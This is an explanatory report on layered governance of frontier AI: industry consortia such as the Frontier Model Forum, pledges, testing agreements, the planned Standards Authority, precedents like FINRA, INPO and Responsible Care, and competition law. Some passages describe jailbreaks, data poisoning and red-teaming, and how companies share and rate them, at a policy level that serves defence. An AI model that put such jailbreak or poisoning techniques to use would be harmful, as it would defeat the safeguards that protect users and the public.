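# Layered AI Governance: How Industry Consortia, Voluntary Testing Agreements, National Laws and International Agreements Fit Together

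## The layers and what each can do

Layered AI governance means that several kinds of rules, made by different bodies and with different legal force, apply to the same AI models at once. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic may belong to an industry body, make public commitments at the White House and at a summit, let government testers examine a model before release, and have legal duties in California and the European Union. Governance includes more than law. In *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, Schiff (2026) counts voluntary standards, industry norms and the practices of individual companies and design teams alongside statutes.

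Many of these rules concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) describes them as able to reason through complex problems, write software and power agents that use digital tools on their own. The models that qualify change as the technology advances, and each law defines the category differently. Much of what outsiders know about such models comes from red-teaming, testing a model by trying to make it fail or do harm, as an adversary would. A red-teamer might pose as a criminal and ask for help breaking into a bank's network.

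### From promises to statutes

The rules differ most in what happens when a company breaks them. A pledge is a public promise with no legal sanction of its own. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed one such pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which covers internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

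Self-regulation means that an industry writes rules for its own members and enforces them. In the United States, for example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that can fine or expel its member stockbroking firms. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI modelled on FINRA, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. But The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are going ahead without government oversight. That would depart from the FINRA model, because FINRA works under a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and gets much of its authority from it.

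In co-regulation, law sets the goals and industry helps write the detailed rules. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models works this way. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that a company may choose to sign the Code and follow it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, the EU's main AI statute. The Code is not binding, but the duties in the Act are, and the European Commission is the sole enforcer of those that apply to models. Of the layers here, only binding law lets a regulator or court act against a company that never agreed to the rule.

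A layer here is one kind of governance arrangement, with its own members, rules, checks and sanctions. Other writers define layers differently. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) runs from law through standards, assessment procedures and testing tools to certification, making a broad demand such as fairness more concrete at each step. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) discusses a "stack" that sorts policy instruments by level of abstraction and grew from eight layers to 15 between 2020 and 2025. Both schemes help trace how a principle becomes a test, but they are less useful for working out who can make a company do something it would rather not do, a question that keeps coming up for frontier models.

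### Why no single layer is enough

Companies know things about their models that nobody else knows. Schiff's list includes trade secrets, details of data sources and model architecture, and know-how about which safety practices are feasible inside an organisation. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that regulators who write fixed rules must know the right action or outcome in advance, and that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for that. Warnings can also stay inside a company. Duball relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model cybersecurity months before a breach at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The breach has since led to a class-action suit against OpenAI.

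Relying on companies alone is a problem because the company that holds the knowledge also bears the cost of acting on it. *Global Trends in AI Governance*, a World Bank study (Appaya and Ng, 2024), acknowledges that industry self-governance can change practice directly where a company builds it into its business model. But the study also says that self-governance is not binding, does not suit especially risky uses in fields such as finance or health care, and invites "ethics-washing", the display of principles for show. It describes binding law as clear and enforceable, but expensive to carry out and liable to go out of date. Still, only governments can compel companies to act, and Schiff notes a common view among scholars of regulation that monitoring achieves little without incentives or punishments.

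A government's power mostly ends at its border, but a company can train a model in one country, run it on servers in another and sell access almost everywhere. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl, agreeing that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The complaint seems fair. The developers promised to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, but the signatories left oversight to national authorities and set no penalty.

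Seven kinds of arrangement bear on frontier models in late 2026. The entries below describe the typical case.

| Layer | Who writes the rules | Who checks | What triggers action | Sanction | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry consortium | Member companies | The members and their staff | A shared threat, or agreement on a new standard | Loss of standing or membership | Developers outside the club; the public |
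| Pledge | Companies, often with a government as host | The company, plus outside auditors if the pledge calls for them | Mostly the company's own judgement | Bad publicity | Companies that did not sign |
| Testing agreement | A government institute and a developer, by contract | Government testers | A new model nearing release | The end of the arrangement | Developers with no agreement; the public, which sees only published results |
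| Flaw disclosure | Developers, through reporting policies; researchers, through custom | The finder, then the developer | Discovery of a weakness | Publication by the finder | Other developers whose models share the flaw |
| Public-private partnership | Officials and companies together | The partners, or auditors they recognise | A new standard, or a company's request for assessment | Loss of a certificate or of buyers' trust | Small firms and civil society groups with no seat |
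| National law | Legislatures and regulators | Regulators and courts | A legal threshold, a release or a reportable incident | Fines, orders, lawsuits | Models below the threshold; much conduct abroad |
| International agreement | Governments, sometimes with companies | Each signatory at home | A summit or a shared alarm | Diplomatic embarrassment | States and companies that stay away |

Flaw disclosure comes from software security. Someone who finds a weakness tells the developer privately, allows time for a repair, and then makes it public. The developer has a reason to fix the weakness quickly because publication is coming.

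Public-private partnerships are a looser category. According to Tanner and colleagues, Singapore runs a scheme that matches companies with independent testers for specific concerns, such as hiring discrimination, without new legislation. Writers on Lawfare, a law and security site, have proposed partnerships that set standards and support a market for audits.

An institution can also work in more than one layer. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), it also offered to help developers establish practices that could later inform formal standards, but said it does not seek to mandate requirements. Its American counterpart is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which was called CAISSI by November 2026. AI CERTs, a certification vendor, repeats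 CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations and notes that CAISI's testers see unreleased models. This access narrows the knowledge gap between companies and governments, but it does not give testers the power to stop a release.

### Persuasion with sanctions behind it

A determined company could ignore the sanctions in six of the seven rows. Whether that makes those layers useless is an old question in the study of regulation, and the most influential answer comes from *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992). The book argues against both the view that companies obey only under threat and the view that gentle persuasion works. Braithwaite had interviewed executives and observed inspectors in industries that included coal mining, pharmaceuticals and nursing homes. He met managers who spent money on compliance when the legal risk of not doing so was close to zero. He also heard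 plenty of talk about responsibility that led to no action. Ayres and Braithwaite concluded that a regulator who mostly punishes will alienate people who meant to comply, while one who only persuades will be exploited by those who did not.

Their solution borrows from game theory. The political scientist John Scholz had modelled regulator and firm as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, the firm can gain by evading a lenient regulator, and the regulator can gain by cracking down on a firm that is trying to comply. But if the firm evades and the regulator cracks down, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Over many rounds, a simple rule called tit-for-tat often does well. The regulator starts by cooperating, punishes as soon as the firm cheats, and forgives as soon as the firm returns to compliance.

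Ayres and Braithwaite turned the rule into an enforcement pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base, where most enforcement happens. Above it, in their example, come a warning letter, civil fines, criminal prosecution, suspension of a licence and finally its permanent loss. A firm that resists moves up, and a firm that cooperates moves back down. Ayres and Braithwaite insist on the middle steps as much as on the top. If a regulator's only sanction is to take a television station off the air, the station knows that nobody would accept that response to a minor breach, so the threat isn't credible. A regulator whose only power over a popular frontier model was to ban it would have much the same problem.

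They drew another pyramid for whole industries. It rises from self-regulation to "enforced self-regulation", then to direct government command with discretionary punishment, and finally to command with automatic punishment. An industry that wants to avoid the next step up has a reason to make the present one work, and its trade association has a reason to press members whose conduct might trigger that step. The September commitment at the White House can be read this way, though Duball notes that Trump still opposes federal legislation, which removes one obvious next step. That leaves state laws, private lawsuits and the federal government's existing powers.

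The evidence for the theory is suggestive. A study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies found a group that Ayres and Braithwaite call "benign big guns", which had enormous powers, such as the central bank's power to take over other banks, but hardly ever used them. This is consistent with the idea that a strong threat lets a regulator rely on gentler methods. But a regulator that had grown too close to its industry might also rarely use its powers. In a later summary, *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite argues that money will capture and corrupt regulation unless a third party takes part alongside the state and the business. In AI, independent researchers, auditors or civil society groups could fill that role.

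It is unclear how well the pyramid fits frontier AI. Tit-for-tat requires that the two sides interact repeatedly, that the regulator notice cheating, and that both sides be able to survive mistakes. A nursing-home inspector can return to a building, walk through it and talk to the residents. By contrast, an AI regulator deals with a handful of developers, relies on them for much of its information, and worries about some harms that might leave it no chance to retaliate.

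### Rules that firms must write and follow

Another approach, which Coglianese and Crum call management-based regulation, tries to work around regulators' lack of knowledge. Officials require a company to identify its own risks, write a plan for controlling them, carry out the plan, keep records and revise the plan as things change, but they do not prescribe how to build the product. Regulators can demand to see the records, and outside auditors can review the plan. Red-teaming fits easily into this approach because a law can require it without listing every attack to try. Coglianese and Crum compare the approach to a dog's leash, which leaves room to move but protects bystanders only while somebody holds it.

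Coglianese and Crum cite research on the approach in other fields, which found less toxic air pollution in US states with pollution-planning laws and fewer foodborne illnesses after food producers had to adopt safety plans. They do not promise the same results for AI, and food processing changes more slowly than AI models, which developers replace every few months. They also find the approach in the EU AI Act, which requires continuous risk management throughout the life of "high-risk" AI systems. The Act also bans some practices outright, such as social scoring by governments, so one law can use both kinds of rule.

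Enforced self-regulation, the second step of Ayres and Braithwaite's industry pyramid, is a related but stricter approach. Braithwaite proposed it in 1982. The company writes its own rules, but a public authority must ratify them, and the state enforces them if the company fails to. Ratification matters because a company could otherwise write itself easy rules. Frontier developers already publish safety frameworks, in which each states what risks it tests for and what it will do at set levels of danger. A law that obliges a developer to write and follow such a framework, as California's does, makes a voluntary practice mandatory, but it does not settle how demanding the framework must be. Coglianese and Crum also leave largely open how strict the required measures should be, how precisely the law should specify them, and whether test results should go only to regulators or to everyone.

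### The order in which the layers appeared

The voluntary layers mostly came before the laws, and companies and governments kept adding to them afterwards. In 2023 leading developers made their first pledges at the White House and founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, while Britain set up the institute that became UK AISI. In 2024 a wider group of companies made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, CAISI's predecessor signed its first testing agreements, and the EU AI Act entered into force. The EU's Code of Practice and California's law on frontier models followed in 2025. After an executive order from Trump in June 2026, US officials began negotiating voluntary standards for the release of new models, as Stan (2026) reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*. The plan for a Standards Authority and the Joint Commitment followed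 in September, and the Paris Declaration in November. The most recent addition is another pledge, the ten Dumfries House Principles. On 4 December LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the principles grew out of a meeting King Charles III hosted in Scotland, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies behind them.

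## Industry consortia: sharing information and writing standards

An industry consortium is a body that competing companies fund and run to share information or write common standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023 to work together on the dangers of the most capable AI models. When Amazon and Meta joined, the Forum described itself as the only industry-supported body dedicated to the safety of frontier models. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which may open by early 2027, is meant to go further and regulate its members, though no law backs either body.

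### How the Forum works

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page, the Forum is a 501(c)(6) non-profit that is funded by its members' fees and does not lobby. That tax category covers trade associations, which US law allows to lobby freely, so the ban is the Forum's own choice. Its member companies can still lobby separately. Chris Meserole, the executive director, cited the policy when he testified to a House subcommittee in June 2026, and said he would refrain from advocating specific measures (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He then advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones. Since the Forum runs one of those channels, his advice seems close to arguing for the industry's preferred arrangement.

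The members also control the board. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six directors, one from each company, and at least four of them work on policy or public affairs. No director comes from a university, a government or a civil society group.

The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in the next. Between 55% and 61% of its spending went on programmes. Most of the research money comes from the separate AI Safety Fund, a $12 million venture that the four founders set up in late 2023 with philanthropic donors such as Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The Forum took over the fund after its first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One recipient, SecureBio,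 built a test of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, to check whether a model could coach someone through dangerous laboratory work. Because every developer can use a test like that, no single developer had much reason to pay for it alone.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a company that wants to join must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must also publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and have review processes that could delay or suspend a release. In addition, it must support outside research and promise funding for at least three years. These conditions require a company to have safety processes but set no minimum standard for them, and the page mentions no procedure for removing a member whose safety practices get worse.

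For membership purposes, a frontier model is one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A developer several months behind the leaders can therefore qualify, but the membership has stayed narrow. In June 2026, Meserole named the same six companies, none of them Chinese. Nvidia and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, were also absent, though both signed the Joint Commitment at the White House three months later.

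### The information-sharing agreement

The Forum's most distinctive activity is running a private channel for companies to warn each other about threats. A jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, often works on more than one company's model. If Google finds one and fixes only its own system, an attacker can still try the same technique on OpenAI's. But a company that warns its rivals also reveals its own weaknesses to them, and its lawyers may worry about how a court would view the exchange.

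According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent about a year working on these problems with its members' experts and lawyers. They defined what the companies could exchange and drew up legal protections. Meanwhile, the Forum tried smaller exchanges, alerting researchers at other firms to jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and to OpenAI's reports on people misusing its models. All six members signed the agreement in March 2025.

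It covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. Besides jailbreaks, they include data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the data from which a model learns.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might pass on what it knows about a group of hackers, their methods, or the traces they leave in a network.
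- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking computer systems or operating autonomously.

The last kind is probably the hardest to share, because competitors can learn about a company's next product from a report that its unreleased model has become much better at hacking. A jailbreak report, by contrast, describes a flaw that the company wants to fix anyway.

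Sharing under the agreement is voluntary, so a member that finds a serious flaw may choose not to report it. Only members take part, and the information they share must bear on major risks to national security and public safety, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks. This excludes prices and product plans. If Google's red-teamers found a phrasing that makes models write attack code, for example, Google would decide whether to report it through the confidential channel. If it did, OpenAI's engineers could test the phrasing on their own models and fix any that failed. The Forum's public description of the agreement mentions no duty to fix the flaw or to tell Google the test results.

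The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that in the first year members exchanged information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum says it also used this information to write guidance on dual-use prompts and to assemble data for testing how models respond. Dual-use prompts are requests that could come from an attacker or from someone with a legitimate purpose, such as a biologist or security engineer.

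The list is plausible, but the update omits the number of warnings, how long companies took to act on them, and any case in which one company's warning led another to fix a flaw. Some secrecy makes sense, because people could use a published jailbreak. But yearly totals would not reveal any jailbreaks, and without them outsiders cannot tell whether companies use the channel often or hardly at all.

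The channel is also narrower than the Forum's founders intended. Their 2023 mandate called for sharing among companies, governments and others with a stake in AI safety. By February 2026 the Forum was planning a pilot with developers outside its membership and, "as needed", further channels including governments. Four months later Meserole told Congress that the hacking abilities of the newest models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had followed a trend of nearly two years and should not have surprised anyone, but that policymakers' awareness of the trend had been relatively low. Many developers had their own voluntary channels to the US government, and the Forum published public reports. If Meserole is right, these channels and reports had not adequately informed policymakers about the trend.

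### Distillation

By 2026 the members also shared a worry about adversarial distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a more capable "teacher" model, which transfers much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. Developers routinely and legitimately do this with their own models. In adversarial distillation, a developer does it on an industrial scale with another company's model, violating that company's terms of service. In February 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each published complaints about this practice.

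Meserole warned that foreign rivals can use distillation to speed up their own AI programmes, and that state-linked hackers can then use the resulting products against the United States. He also warned that anyone can misuse a distilled model once its developer releases it openly, because it learns the original model's abilities without its safeguards. He argued that efforts to protect critical infrastructure would fail without a parallel effort against distillation.

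Distillation fits awkwardly into the 2025 agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page, which includes updates up to May 2026, still lists the original three categories and has no separate entry for distillation. A company could report a distillation campaign as a threat, especially if the distillers used fake accounts. But a distiller may get what it needs by asking ordinary questions through paid access, without a break-in or jailbreak. The Forum's members also have a commercial interest in stopping cheap copies of their products, so an exchange about suspected copiers could become an agreement about which customers to refuse. This may be why Meserole asked for clearer official guidance on what firms can share under antitrust and export-control law, and said that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

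### Writing common standards

A consortium that shares information soon needs common terms for it. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) defines a standard as a commonly agreed way of doing something. Standards can be technical, such as a procedure for testing a product's reliability, or managerial, such as a rule for who in a company must review a risk. Companies adopt them by choice, but a standard can become hard to avoid once enough of the market uses it.

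The Forum began by publishing guidance. Its issue briefs and technical reports cover how to assess dangerous capabilities, where to set risk thresholds, and how to carry out the safety frameworks its members publish. A March 2025 brief sorted the results of biological safety tests into those developers should publish, those they should share only with trusted experts, and those they should keep private. A May 2025 brief described an emerging consensus on when a model's biological abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards.

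The Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework comes closer to a technical standard. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that two companies may judge the same jailbreak differently, and that a team may spend its time repairing a harmless one while a dangerous one stays open. The framework combines scores in four categories: capability gain and capability scope, which concern what the jailbreak unlocks, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery, which concern how readily an attacker could use and find it. A jailbreak that any user can copy and that yields working attack tools should score far above one that takes an expert days and produces information already in textbooks.

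Software security has long had a comparable scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which helps engineers decide what to repair first. The Forum's scale is new, and the Forum has yet to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. It is taking public comments until 21 December 2026 and will review them with its members. A high rating does not oblige a company to repair the flaw by any particular date.

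On 4 December the Forum also announced a technical committee, and complained that people use "audit" and similar words interchangeably. The six signatories of the Joint Commitment had just agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, but set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. In finance, an auditor compares a company's accounts with written accounting rules and signs an opinion on them. In AI, a firm might spend a week trying to jailbreak a model, read a developer's safety documents, or check whether staff followed the company's own framework, and call any of these an audit. With a common vocabulary, readers would know which of these the firm had done. However, the Forum's members are also the companies that auditors will examine, so a loose definition would suit them.

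### The planned Standards Authority

The Forum can recommend practices but was not set up to discipline anyone. The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI grew out of a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a self-regulatory body modeled on FINRA. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

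Stan reported, from accounts that followed The Information's original story, that the authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Each of these roles would meet a need. Developers now largely choose their own tests and can choose their own auditors, so results are hard to compare across companies. But testing before release may come late in a model's life. The UK's AISI warned in October that risks were now emerging earlier, while companies are still developing their systems, and that several of the practices for managing them had not kept up.

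The three companies first wanted a body under federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies then decided to proceed on their own, and they hope to launch the authority at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They have not yet said what enforcement powers it will have.

### FINRA: membership as a condition of doing business

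Congress laid the basis for FINRA in 1938, when it allowed associations of brokers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and discipline their own members. The main association, the NASD, merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form FINRA. Since 1983 the law has required nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to belong, so expulsion puts a firm out of that business. The SEC must approve most FINRA rules before they take effect, and it hears appeals against FINRA's punishments.

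Even this arrangement can fail. In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, found that dealers in most large stocks on Nasdaq, the market that the NASD ran, almost never quoted prices with an odd number of eighths of a dollar. Prices then moved in eighths, so avoiding the odd ones kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. The SEC investigated and concluded in 1996 that the NASD had failed to enforce its rules against the dealers, who had too much influence over it. The NASD separated its regulatory arm from the market and promised to spend $100 million more on enforcement over five years. FINRA's by-laws now give public representatives more board seats than the industry.

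The dealers' association had missed or tolerated what two outsiders could see in trading data, and a public regulator had to force a change. An AI authority with no government above it would have no equivalent of the SEC to correct it. Outsiders would also have less data to work with, since developers do not publish complete or nearly complete records of their safety tests.

Making the Standards Authority's rules compulsory would also raise a constitutional problem. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body may not exercise that sort of government power unsupervised. A voluntary association can expel its own members without raising this problem. But if Congress wanted to make every frontier developer obey the Standards Authority, it would probably have to put a public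 agency above it, and the current plan doesn't include one.

### INPO: inspection by people who know the work

The nuclear industry's experience may be more relevant because, like AI, nuclear power involves a few operators of a complicated technology and a fear of rare disasters. US power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company that runs a US nuclear power plant belongs.

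INPO sends teams to each plant roughly every two years. The teams, which include engineers and operators on loan from other companies, watch the staff at work, question them and compare what they see with INPO's standards of good performance. INPO then gives the plant a confidential rating. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994), the best-known study of the institute, describes meetings where chief executives learned how their plants compared with everyone else's, and where being near the bottom in front of their peers was itself a punishment.

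Embarrassment was not always enough to make a company change, and the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania resisted years of criticism from INPO. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then severely criticised the company's management, and the president and chief executive left in 1988. The NRC's power gave weight to INPO's advice, much as Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid would predict.

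Reactor operators also had financial reasons to cooperate. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. Under federal law, all reactor operators must contribute if an accident at one plant causes damage that exceeds that plant's insurance. The companies also had little to lose by helping one another, since most were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers.

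Emergency shutdowns became much rarer after INPO began its work, but the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years, so INPO was not solely responsible. Years of inspections by both organizations also failed to catch damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where acid had eaten through most of the steel at one spot on the reactor's lid by the time workers discovered the cavity in 2002.

Frontier AI shares some of these conditions. There are few leading developers, a catastrophe at one would bring public anger and new laws down on the rest, and their engineers know enough to inspect one another's safety work. But they compete for the same customers, and an Anthropic engineer inspecting OpenAI would see what OpenAI most wants to hide. They also have no mutual insurer that could raise their premiums. Nuclear inspectors had decades of operating experience and measures such as unplanned shutdowns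 to tell a good plant from a bad one, while AI developers still disagree about what makes a good safety test.

INPO's method also has a drawback for the public, who cannot read the inspection results. Staff speak frankly to inspectors partly because of this secrecy. When a campaign group sought INPO reports held by the NRC, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the agency could withhold them, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release them. Meserole raised the same issue in 2026 when he asked for clarity about when sensitive material that companies volunteer to agencies might become public. A firm promise of secrecy would probably produce more candour, but everyone else would have to rely on the inspectors.

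### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

The chemical industry tried self-regulation with much weaker enforcement. In 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. Canadian chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the main US trade association adopted it in 1988. Members had to sign principles and follow codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and preparing for emergencies. In its first decade the US programme did not require outside inspectors to check compliance, and the association did not expel companies that failed to comply.

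In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tested whether the programme worked. Large US plants must report their toxic chemical releases to the federal government. King and Lenox used reports covering 1987 to 1996 to estimate how much each plant polluted compared with others of its size and industry, and then compared members with non-members. The programme had attracted a disproportionate number of poor performers, and its members improved more slowly than non-members.

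King and Lenox could not assign companies to the programme at random, so part of the difference may reflect the kind of company that joined. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) used data up to 2001 and statistical methods designed to deal with this problem. They found that membership raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. A likely explanation is that a company could benefit from the programme's reputation, and perhaps face milder criticism, whether or not it did what the programme required.

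The same two researchers also found, in a companion study, that members had fewer industrial accidents. A possible explanation for both results is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, so managers have reason to use good advice on preventing one, whereas air pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If that is right, an AI consortium should do best on dangers that hurt the developer directly, such as the theft of a model or an embarrassing jailbreak, and worse where the harm falls on strangers and nobody can easily trace it back to the company.

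The US association began to require independent certification in the 2000s. The Standards Authority's founders seem to have learned from this history, since they plan for it to certify auditors. Certification helps only if an auditor who gives a powerful member a failing result can expect to be hired again.

### The argument over self-regulation

Mueller and Yoo defend private standards but concede that these standards bind nobody and that industry can capture the bodies that write them. They argue that private standards should be compared with governments as they exist, and cite the economist Harold Demsetz's warning against the "nirvana fallacy" of rejecting a workable arrangement because it falls short of an ideal one. Private bodies, they say, draw on the people who know the technology best and can revise a standard faster than a legislature can amend a law. They add that companies can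 try competing standards in parallel and keep the better ones, and that a standard can spread across borders without a treaty. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, also welcomed September's pledge as a path towards self-regulation, but said other questions about governing frontier AI remained open.

The comparison with real governments is somewhat persuasive in the United States, where the White House has declined to supervise the authority and opposes federal legislation. But Mueller and Yoo are defending something more open than either the Forum or the planned authority: consensus standards written by companies, academics, civil society and engineers together. One of their examples is the Internet Engineering Task Force, which wrote many of the internet's basic protocols. It has no formal membership,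 and anyone may join its email discussions or attend its meetings. Three companies designing an authority for themselves is a far less open process, and a public comment period only partly makes up for that.

Companies also had a commercial reason to follow internet standards, because a product that ignored the common protocols could not connect to anything. Safety standards lack this advantage. A company that skips a biosecurity test can sell a model that works just as well for its customers, and may release it sooner. Speed and expertise help a private body write a good safety standard, but they do not give a company a reason to follow it when a competitor is about to release a better model.

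Critics of self-regulation start from that problem. Stan noted that Bill Gates had called self-regulation insufficient for AI in the week before the plan became public, and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, had also criticised the idea of AI companies policing themselves. Clegg's view is notable because he spent years on the companies' side. The precedents give some support to both men's doubts, though their opinions are not evidence of how the new authority would perform. FINRA and INPO both had a public regulator behind them and could make a bad record expensive for a member. Responsible Care had neither advantage in its first decade, and its members did worse on pollution than companies outside the programme.

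The Standards Authority currently looks more like early Responsible Care than like FINRA. An expelled developer would lose some reputation but could keep selling its models. The authority would also find it awkward to expel Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, since each would be a founder. If its rules delayed a release, members would lose ground to developers that had never joined, and competition law might limit how far rivals could agree to wait.

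The founders could still fix some of this without federal action. They could give outsiders a majority on the board, as the brokers eventually did, let inspectors choose what to examine, and publish each member's results. They could also write standards precise enough for insurers and large customers to put into their contracts, so that a failed audit would cost a developer money. The three companies would find it easiest to agree on these steps before the authority opens, while none of them knows which will fail an audit first.

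## Competition law and cooperation between rivals

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, forbids rival companies to make agreements that weaken competition between them. It applies to the Frontier Model Forum and would apply to the planned Standards Authority, because their members sell competing products. Most safety work causes no legal difficulty, but measures that keep a product off the market can, such as an agreement to hold back a dangerous model or to slow development until safety research catches up. Customers normally gain when rivals compete to release better products, so a court may treat an agreement to limit that competition as harmful to customers, even if the motive is safety.

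Companies may also avoid lawful cooperation because they are unsure where the legal limits are. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the mere possibility of an antitrust case can deter developers from working together on safety. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what coordination existing law allows.

### The American test

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", so a plaintiff must first prove that an agreement existed. A company that decides alone to delay its model has not made an agreement, and rivals that follow its example have not necessarily made one either.

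If there was an agreement, the court must decide how closely to examine it. Courts treat a few kinds as illegal in themselves ("per se"), including agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or cut output. Defendants in these cases cannot avoid liability by showing that their prices were reasonable or that nobody was harmed, and executives can go to prison.

Courts judge most other agreements case by case, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition in a particular market, for example by raising prices or lowering quality. The defendants can reply that it also helped competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can then try to show that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefit. Michael Carrier, a law professor, found that between 1999 and 2009 courts threw out 97% of rule-of-reason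 cases at the first step. The choice of test therefore strongly affects who wins.

Restraints are hard to defend on safety grounds under either test. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that defendants cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful, and that such claims should be put to Congress.

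If AI developers defended an agreement to slow down by saying that racing is dangerous, they would be making much the same argument as the engineers. A stronger argument would be that the agreement improves the product, for instance because customers buy more AI when they can trust the safety tests. That argument is plausible for an agreement to use a common test, but strained for an agreement to pause development.

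### Article 101 in the European Union

The EU's equivalent is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Its first paragraph prohibits agreements and looser "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition, and it specifically mentions limits on technical development. If an agreement restricts competition by its object, the European Commission does not have to prove that it had any effect, so this category resembles the American per se rule.

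Article 101(3) provides an exemption that American law lacks. An agreement that restricts competition is lawful if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. The companies must prove all four conditions. In principle even a restriction by object can qualify, though few do. Companies that break Article 101 risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

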